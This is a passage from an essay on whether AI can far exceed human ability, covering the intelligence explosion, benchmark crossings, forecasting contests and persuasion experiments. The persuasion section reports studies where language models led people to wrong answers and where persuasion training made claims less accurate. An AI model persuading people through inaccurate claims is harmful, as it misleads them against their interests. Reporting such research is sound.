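Someone could accept all this and still expect progress to slow near the human level, because people do the research and perhaps can build minds only as good as their own. Chalmers thinks this is possible but sees little reason to believe that the limit on what we can build would fall exactly at our own level. People often build machines that surpass them in particular skills. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, which its engineers could not have done. A more plausible objection is that the problems get harder while the number of good researchers stays about the same. The usual reply is that human-level machines can join the research and be copied in very large numbers. But the extra researchers help only if their work keeps producing better machines.

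That is the assumption behind the third premise, and Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis. Let *G*(*x*) be the ability of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the ability of the best system that *x* could create. The thesis holds that whenever *a* is more able than *b*,

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

Suppose people build a system 10 per cent more able than themselves. By the thesis, that system can build one at least 10 per cent more able than itself, and so on. After *n* generations, the newest system is at least 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times as able as we are, which is more than a hundred times after 49 generations. Now suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. Every generation is still better than the last, but no system is ever more than about 21 per cent more able than we are. Progress would pass the human level without stopping, but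 it would not produce superintelligence.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This is thin evidence, because Turing worked with other people's ideas and machinery, and any famous inventor is bound to be a case where a small difference had large results. A better defence is that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system, for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

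Chalmers also concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. For readers who doubt that there is a single scale, he restates the argument so that *G* can be a specific ability, such as programming, provided that increases in it lead to further increases and to gains in other important abilities. He expects that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a choice by people or machines not to cause one.

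### How long machines take to cross the human range

Bostrom's "few moments" prediction can be checked against some of the history of AI. The research group AI Impacts (2020) worked out when programs first matched human beginners at various tasks and when they first matched or beat the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, Rybka, rated 2902 | about 49 |
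| Go | before 1987 | 2017, AlphaGo | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956, Arthur Samuel's program | 1994, Chinook | about 38 |
| Recognising images | 2012, 15.3% error | 2015, 4.5% error | 3 |

Chess has the best records, because players have Elo ratings, a points system in which a beginner has about 800 and the highest anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) says machines passed the best humans in the year when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. It uses this measure instead of Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov because a player can win a match against someone with a higher rating. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts the crossing a year earlier than the 2020 paper does, with a program called Shredder 9. The date of 1957 is less certain, because it comes from a graph whose maker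 gave no source.

The marks for the other games are rougher. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Katja Grace relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which did not play in tournaments. For the top mark, she notes that AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017 and that an October version beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. In draughts, Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after they had drawn six games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) cites reports that a demonstration of Samuel's program raised IBM's share price as part of its evidence that the program had reached beginner level.

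Image recognition looks like the exception because the human range there is much narrower. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its beginner level on five people, who named between 74 and 89 per cent of the images correctly. It based its top level on one trained annotator, who had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Nobody spends a lifetime learning to label photographs, so machines only had to improve from the level of casual volunteers to that of someone who had practised. If people had competed at it for centuries, as they have at chess, machines would probably have taken longer to cross the human range.

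In the three board games, then, Bostrom's picture is wrong about speed. Chess programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play a whole game, and then needed half a century to beat everyone. On this line Einstein really is way off on the right. But the train did not stop. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. Under the Elo formula, the expected score of the weaker player is

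1 / (1 + 10<sup>676/400</sup>) ≈ 0.02,

so Carlsen at his peak could expect about two points from a hundred games. The figure is only approximate, since programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents.

### Faster crossings by general systems

A defender of Bostrom can answer that these were mostly narrow systems built by hand, and that general systems will cross the range faster. Results in competition mathematics partly support this. In July 2024, Google DeepMind systems scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal score, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, a gold-medal score, within the contestants' time limit. Some teenage contestants still scored higher. AI systems have since solved open research problems.

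A more recent paper, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), bears directly on Good's argument because it tests how well models choose experiments, a skill that people use to build better AI. Its eight research tasks cover areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding model carries it out, and the first model reads the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same rules with the same coding model. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt at each task as the expert level.

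The main measure is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needs. GPT-4, from 2023, had a ratio of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.84, just short of the expert level of 1, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, equivalent to doing the expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17. With only eight tasks the uncertainty is large, and the 95 per cent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

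The scores of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Going from half to twice the expert level takes two doublings, which would take 28 months at the old rate and 6 at the new one. Six months would be much faster than machines passed the human level in chess. But the acceleration is in efficiency. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored how much computing each side had used, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout.

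Opus 5.5 isn't superhuman at this task in the strict sense, because the best of two or three recruited experts may be well short of the best person in the world. But the comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, since it sets the average of a model's six runs against the best human attempt. To look for invention, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't point to a limit specific to machines. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something and benefit from it.

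Even so, running experiments efficiently is only one part of building a better successor. The proportionality thesis is about how much better the next system is, and nobody has measured that directly.

### Which tasks get counted

The crossing times come from a biased sample. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began from AI Impacts' question about how long machines took to cross the human range in skills "where machines have surpassed humans". This excludes every task at which machines are still between beginner and expert level. The true average must therefore be longer than the average for completed crossings, and machines may never cross the range in some tasks.

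People can record that a machine has passed the human level only on tasks they can score. Chess has ratings and ImageNet has labels, but there is no agreed score for running a school well or comforting a friend. The tasks with scores are not a random selection, because developers also need a score to train a system by rewarding results. Machines are therefore likely to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to score.

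A test can also be too easy to show that machines have passed people. In 2015, image-recognition systems supposedly crossed the human range when they beat one annotator's score on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues at MIT (2023) measured how long people have to look at an image before they can recognise it, and found that ImageNet has too few of the hard images that take seconds of viewing. People still outperformed the recognition systems in 2023.

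Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are quick to score. To check how much this helped the models, they hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, so that a model had to work out for itself what a good result would look like. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12, slightly above the expert level, to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their scores might have fallen just as far. Neither version tests the ability to pick problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of a researcher's taste, because someone else had already chosen the problems.

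## The case that little lies above the human level

Machines can far surpass people only at tasks where performance much better than ours is possible, as it was in chess and Go. The physicist David Deutsch and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give different reasons to think that such tasks are exceptions. Deutsch argues that a mind could be faster than ours but not of a higher kind. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits performance at many practical tasks and that trained people are already close to the limit.

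### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch's argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), builds on Turing's discovery of the universal computer, a single machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. It has three premises:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including whatever goes on in a mind.
2. A person with pencil and paper can follow a universal computer's instructions, so people can carry out any computation.
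3. People can create and understand any explanation that there is to be found.

It follows that another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory. People can increase both with machines, so no being could understand something that we could never understand.

Few computer scientists would dispute the second premise, and most accept the first. The argument depends mainly on the third, which doesn't follow from the other two. A patient child could carry out by hand every step of a program that proves a theorem and have no idea what the theorem means. Deutsch defends the third premise partly by analogy. Roman numerals become unmanageable for large numbers, but a small change, letting a digit's value depend on its position, makes it possible to write any number. He thinks human thought made a similar jump from a limited range to an unlimited one, and that no further jump is possible. He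 also argues that believing in a realm only superhuman minds could explain is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The usual reply is that people have limited time and memory. Take a computation of 10<sup>15</sup> steps, about as many low-precision arithmetic operations as one H100 chip can do in a second. Someone who did one step a second by hand, without sleeping, would need

10<sup>15</sup> seconds / 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 32 million years.

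That is about 400,000 lifetimes. Copying out the 80 gigabytes in the chip's memory would also take some 27 million pages, at 3,000 characters a page.

Deutsch can answer that nobody needs to do the steps by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the plan of the proof and leave the cases to the machine. This works well when the explanation is much shorter than the computation. But some truths may have no short explanation, and then a person who relies on the machine knows that the answer is right but not why.

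The difference between a second and 32 million years is still one of degree, since the person and the chip carry out the same steps, but for most purposes the shared steps hardly matter when one takes so much longer. A doctor who reaches the correct diagnosis after the patient has died has not matched one who reaches it in time. Understanding also has a time limit, because someone has to hold the parts of an explanation in mind together, and 400,000 people who each followed one part would not add up to a person who understood it.

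Deutsch's argument also applies equally to everyone. If all people are universal explainers, then Einstein and Bostrom's "village idiot" both qualify, yet only Einstein discovered general relativity. Universal explainers can therefore differ enormously in what they achieve. A machine could be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond most people, and so be superhuman at physics, without being a higher kind of mind.

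The philosopher Colin McGinn denies the third premise. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he argues that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to a truth, meaning that it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys can grasp much that rats cannot, people can grasp much that monkeys cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with us. He thinks human minds are probably closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness.

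If McGinn is right, there is room for a higher kind of mind, though people might be unable to build one on purpose. Deutsch's supporters can reply that a rat cannot ask about electrons, while people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and that this ability to state a question may be what makes us different. Neither that ability nor our failure so far proves whether we can answer every question we can state. The best evidence for McGinn would be a machine whose explanation kept yielding correct predictions while capable people, with years of help, made no progress in understanding it.

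### Chance as the limit

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count what people can do with machines as human ability, as Deutsch does. They write that modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because their knowledge and tools have improved. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI.

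This way of comparing can make the claim true by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair then plays as well as the program, but only because the program chooses the moves. To be testable, the claim has to limit which tools people may use.

Their predictions do include such a limit. They argue that few practical tasks are like chess, where speed gives machines a huge advantage. Many tasks, they say, have a lot of "irreducible error", which no method can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and people are already about as accurate as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting political events such as elections, least of all when those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make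 the same prediction about "the task of persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They also admit that they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. The word "meaningfully" leaves the same question open, since they don't say by how much machines would have to win.

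The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to fall at the human level. Human talent varies so much that the best person in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. Methods also improve. Someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020.

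That reply works well against anyone who thinks the human level is a natural barrier, but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who chose tasks where they think chance leaves little room for anyone to do better. If the best possible forecaster is only slightly better than a sensible guess, every competent forecaster is close to the best, and it would not be a coincidence that people are. The history of improving methods also fits both views, because forecasters approaching a limit still improve, but by less each time. The AI Futures Project partly concedes the example, since it thinks there is probably some room to improve in forecasting but "it may not be very much".

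### How much room a forecaster has

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>,

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong scores 1. The instructions that researchers gave to language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) name two skills that improve the score. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who says "70 per cent chance of rain" every day, in a town where it rains on 70 per cent of days, has perfect calibration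 and no resolution.

Suppose an event has a true probability *q*. The expected score of someone who says *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

The first term on the right is due to chance, and no skill can reduce it. The second is the forecaster's error. If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One who says 0.6 expects 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and one who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. The forecaster who says 0.6 has therefore achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement over knowing nothing, and nobody could beat that score by more than 0.01 on average.

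A gap that small is also hard to detect. On a single question, the perfect forecaster scores 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. With that much variation, it would take about 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. In a contest with a hundred questions, the perfect forecaster could easily finish second.

But the "true probability" depends on what the forecaster can know. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) defines the limit relative to the information available. When that information has almost no bearing on the outcome, as often happens far in advance, all methods converge on the same minimum error, and a more complex model doesn't help. New information can lower the minimum. Suppose half of those 70 per cent events are really 90 per cent events, the other half are 50 per cent events,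 and a perfect forecaster learns which are which. The forecaster's expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

A machine that can read far more than a person before the deadline has a lower minimum, which weakens the argument that speed matters little outside games. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives examples in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). To answer questions in one tournament, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The election results were public, but few human forecasters would have read them. De Neufville estimates that the system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

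### Machines against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on two kinds of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from series of figures such as share prices. It takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of particular events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgement about events with no close precedent.

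In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced its results in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. For each leading system, the institute calculated a one-sided p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a gap this large in overall accuracy if the system and the superforecasters were equally good. The values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

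High p-values mean the data are compatible with equality, but also with modest differences in either direction. The institute says its results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that AI systems may yet become more accurate than the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, so improving machines are being compared with human forecasts from two years ago. The human forecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and randomised trials found that teams do better. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, seem to Good Judgment to be dataset questions.

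Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is in effect the crowd's estimate of the probability. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of it at 100 per cent, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a correct forecast of 100 per cent instead of 92 improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to distinguish judgement from luck.

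A pseudonymous analyst worked out how far copying could take a forecaster. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, uses ForecastBench's own scale, the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √*B*) for a Brier score *B*. Always saying 50 per cent gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. In August 2026 the market questions gave these scores:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
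| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Anyone who could submit the price from the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Copying the price explains much of the ordinary models' results, though they would have done better to submit it unchanged. Copying doesn't explain Cassi's result, since even a system that copied the latest price would have scored four points less. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some cited them in explaining their forecasts. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price available to them. Only Cassi and the superforecasters show reasonable evidence of beating the price, and that evidence disappears after correcting for testing so many entries at once.

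The two-year gap is harder to adjust for. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. By August their score was 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. It fell because the index scales every score to the difficulty of the whole question pool, and the newer questions were harder. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline. When the blogger Scott Alexander surveyed the field on 19 November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the July comparison was still the ForecastBench result to cite.

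### Live contests

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has run contests that avoid most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and a team made up of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other, and the bots never see their answers. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

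so zero means equality and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Ben Wilson gives the results so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last column converts each average into the probability that bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 70 per cent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 70% |
|---|---|---|
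| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the bots were clearly losing and their scores were getting worse. A year later the gap had almost closed, and the summer difference was not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). Individual professionals still had an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

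Results from open tournaments are similar. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Summer Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

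Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, and the American midterms of November 2026 showed that good forecasters could still beat a market. Superforecasters' predictions from the day before the vote had an average Brier score of 0.086 across 16 Senate races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). The scores are based on a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, but the superforecasters led either way. Sixteen races is a small sample, especially since races tend to swing together, and the comparison included no AI system. Still, the result suggests that it was possible to make a better forecast than the market price.

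### A limit or a crossing

We would expect the score to climb from −20 to almost zero if machines were approaching a limit that the professionals had already reached, but also if machines were about to overtake them. Only results from later seasons can distinguish the two. If chance is the limit, the score should stay near zero however much the models improve; otherwise, it should become positive and keep rising.

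Two seasons of scores near zero are not enough to settle the question. The one-point rise between spring and summer has a p-value of 0.784, so it may be noise. The spring score, based on 99 questions, had a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On this scale, someone who said 60 per cent when the true probability was 70 per cent would trail a perfect forecaster by about 2.2 points. A contest of this size could miss a gap that large in either direction.

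Equal scores also don't show that either side has reached the limit. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, the professionals forecast 0.6 and the bots forecast 0.8. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.22, but their average, 0.7, has a better expected score of 0.21. Metaculus could therefore test for room to improve by averaging the two teams' forecasts. If the average reliably beat both teams, neither had reached the limit. If it beat neither, that would be some evidence for a limit, although both teams might share the same mistakes.

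Other evidence suggests that forecasters still have some room to improve. De Neufville points out that AI forecasters still fail to read some web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability. None of these faults comes from chance. Alexander reports that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Any single miss could be bad luck, but a better forecaster could correct repeated errors in the same direction. In the summer of 2026, for example, both gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one.

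De Neufville writes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. When professionals do this in a contest against AI, a draw understates how far AI has come relative to unaided people. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for "simple automated tools", but a language model that does a week's research in half an hour is hardly a simple tool.

Their forecasting prediction still stands as of December 2026, because no contest has shown AI outperforming trained teams by a meaningful margin. Their reason for it remains unproved, since the evidence shows that machines have matched professionals but not that either is near the best possible score.

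A better test would use events whose true probabilities researchers can find out. The Forecasting Research Institute is working with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build up civilisations. As Alexander explains, researchers can replay a saved game many times and observe the range of outcomes, which nobody can do with an election. They could then calculate the chance term *q*(1 − *q*) directly and see how far above it people and machines score. This would measure headroom, which comparing two imperfect forecasters can't do, but only in Freeciv, where random events may not resemble politics.

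### Persuasion

Persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, has no equivalent of forecasting's *q*(1 − *q*). Persuaders fail mostly because listeners resist, and nobody knows how much of that resistance a perfect persuader could overcome. The claim that people are near the limit is therefore harder to support for persuasion than for forecasting. The AI Futures Project asks whether someone who had seen only their native village could have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan.

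Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent also received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81 per cent higher (95 per cent interval, 26 to 161 per cent) than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of the human opponents.

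Narayanan and Kapoor object to most such tests because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Even a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity doesn't satisfy them, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to meeting the objection in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, which paid participants for correct answers. Over a thousand people took a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was the model and 59.9 per cent when it was a person. When the persuader was arguing for a wrong answer, the model's advantage was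 about ten percentage points.

People who followed the model's bad advice lost money, so in a sense it persuaded them to act against their own interest, but it did so by misleading them about a fact. That is different from talking someone into an action they can see will harm them. The stakes were also small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants with a financial incentive, whereas the prediction concerns trained people. Few ethics committees would approve a closer test, which would compare the model with experienced salespeople or negotiators and use listeners who had something substantial to lose.

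*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied considerably between studies, so the average combines cases where the model won with cases where it lost. The studies also tested models that are now old, and average parity between a mix of models and a mix of people is weak evidence about the best of either.

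The most direct evidence of room for improvement in persuasion comes from an experiment with no human persuaders. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Training would have added much less if the models had already been close to the limit of what any persuader can achieve. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so some of the gain may have come from claims that a more careful speaker would avoid.

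## The case that intelligence has no single scale

Anyone who asks how much room there is above the human level assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects that assumption. He writes that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each combines many kinds of thinking and is better at some than at others. By his account, a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. Kelly objects to charts such as Bostrom's, which treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. He expects future machines to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

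The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because mental abilities can interfere with one another. Young children learn quickly because their minds are changing quickly, but those rapid changes also make them poor long-term planners. If such trade-offs are common, no mind can be the best at everything.

Moravec's paradox is perhaps the best evidence from machines that intelligence has no single scale. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. By 2024 computers had long done complex mathematics, but most robots still struggled to fold laundry or turn a doorknob. The usual explanation is that evolution made people so good at walking and seeing that they don't notice how difficult these are. On Bostrom's line, a machine should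 pass the mouse before it reaches the chess grandmaster, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without being able to find food as a mouse can.

But some comparisons still make sense when there are many abilities. Suppose a person scores 5 for memory, 5 for planning and 5 for movement, and a machine scores 9, 8 and 2. With equal weights, the machine averages 6.3, which is higher than the person's 5. If movement counts for 60 per cent and the other two for 20 per cent each, the machine's average falls to 4.6, which is lower than the person's. Neither answer is the right one, but a machine that scored 9, 8 and 6 would beat the person under any weights, and it would be reasonable to call it more intelligent.

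Kelly's stronger claim, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, therefore requires both that intelligence has many dimensions and that, as he predicts, no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. He supports this prediction by analogy with the industrial revolution. Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone, but after two hundred years no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The analogy is fair, though it concerns what engineers have built so far.

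### Good at chess for a human

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv develop the argument furthest, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence doesn't have to be general to be extremely useful.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
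4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. Researchers should aim at what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

The first position is the important one for the human level. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because people define generality by what people do. An educated adult can manage a wide range of tasks, but few could compose like Beethoven. A more careful defender of human generality would say that people can *learn* almost anything, even though no one person does. The reply is that even Magnus Carlsen, who has adapted to chess as well as any human ever has, plays far worse than programs that are no longer difficult to write. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and people in general are bad at it.

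Goldfeder and colleagues seem right that Carlsen is bad at chess, and the example usefully corrects anyone who thinks a world champion plays almost perfectly. But it is an odd argument against scales, because it relies on chess ratings to place Carlsen and the computers on a single scale. The example shows that the scale for one task can extend far beyond human ability, which Bostrom and Chalmers would readily accept. Goldfeder and colleagues need a different argument to show that there is no *overall* scale, and they turn to a theorem for it.

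### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern what a learner can achieve without any assumptions about its task. A tiny case shows how they work. There are three objects, A, B and C, and each has the label yes or no. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite. There are eight possible ways to label the objects:

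| Labels of A, B, C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. Any other learner, however sophisticated, would get the same score, because each pair of labels for A and B leaves two possible labels for C, and any guess matches only one of them. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that every situation in which a learner does well has an "inverse" in which it does badly. Averaged over all situations, no learner does better than random guessing on cases it has not seen.

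Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything, and that a learner succeeds by fitting its target. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the second point precise by showing that a learner's expected performance depends on how well its assumptions match the problems it meets. But the theorem doesn't show that specialists do better in general, because a specialist also scores half on average across all eight labellings. It shows that a learner must make some assumptions, but not how narrow they have to be.

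One objection is that the average treats all labellings as equally likely, but the real world is orderly. If labels were random, twenty objects in a row would all have the label yes about once in a million times (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). Yet such patterns are common in the real world, where the sun has risen every day on record. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that a preference for simple rules is enough for learning wherever the data are simple. A learner that makes this single, very broad assumption could handle an enormous variety of tasks.

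Someone can still ask how we know that the order will continue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) admits that the usual answer is circular, since we expect induction to work because it has worked. If all labellings were equally likely, we could infer nothing about the twenty-first label from twenty yeses. This problem, which David Hume raised, is real, but it doesn't help the case for specialisation, because without the assumption of order we would also have no reason to expect a protein-folding program to work tomorrow.

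Goldfeder and colleagues' second version of the argument doesn't depend on disorder. A system has finite energy. If it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but learning to read helps a person with law, medicine and cookery at once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity, which machine learning researchers call negative transfer.

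Which effect is larger depends on the case. AlphaFold, which was built only to predict protein shapes, is evidence for specialised systems, while competition mathematics offers some evidence for general ones. Systems that Google DeepMind built for mathematics earned a silver-medal score at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, and general language models earned gold-medal scores a year later. The year of progress between them makes the comparison imperfect, but the results are hard to reconcile with a rule that specialists always win. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a large model specialises internally by sending different inputs to different parts of itself, as some models do. But if a single system can contain all the specialists it needs, the whole system is general in the sense most people care about.

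### General or universal

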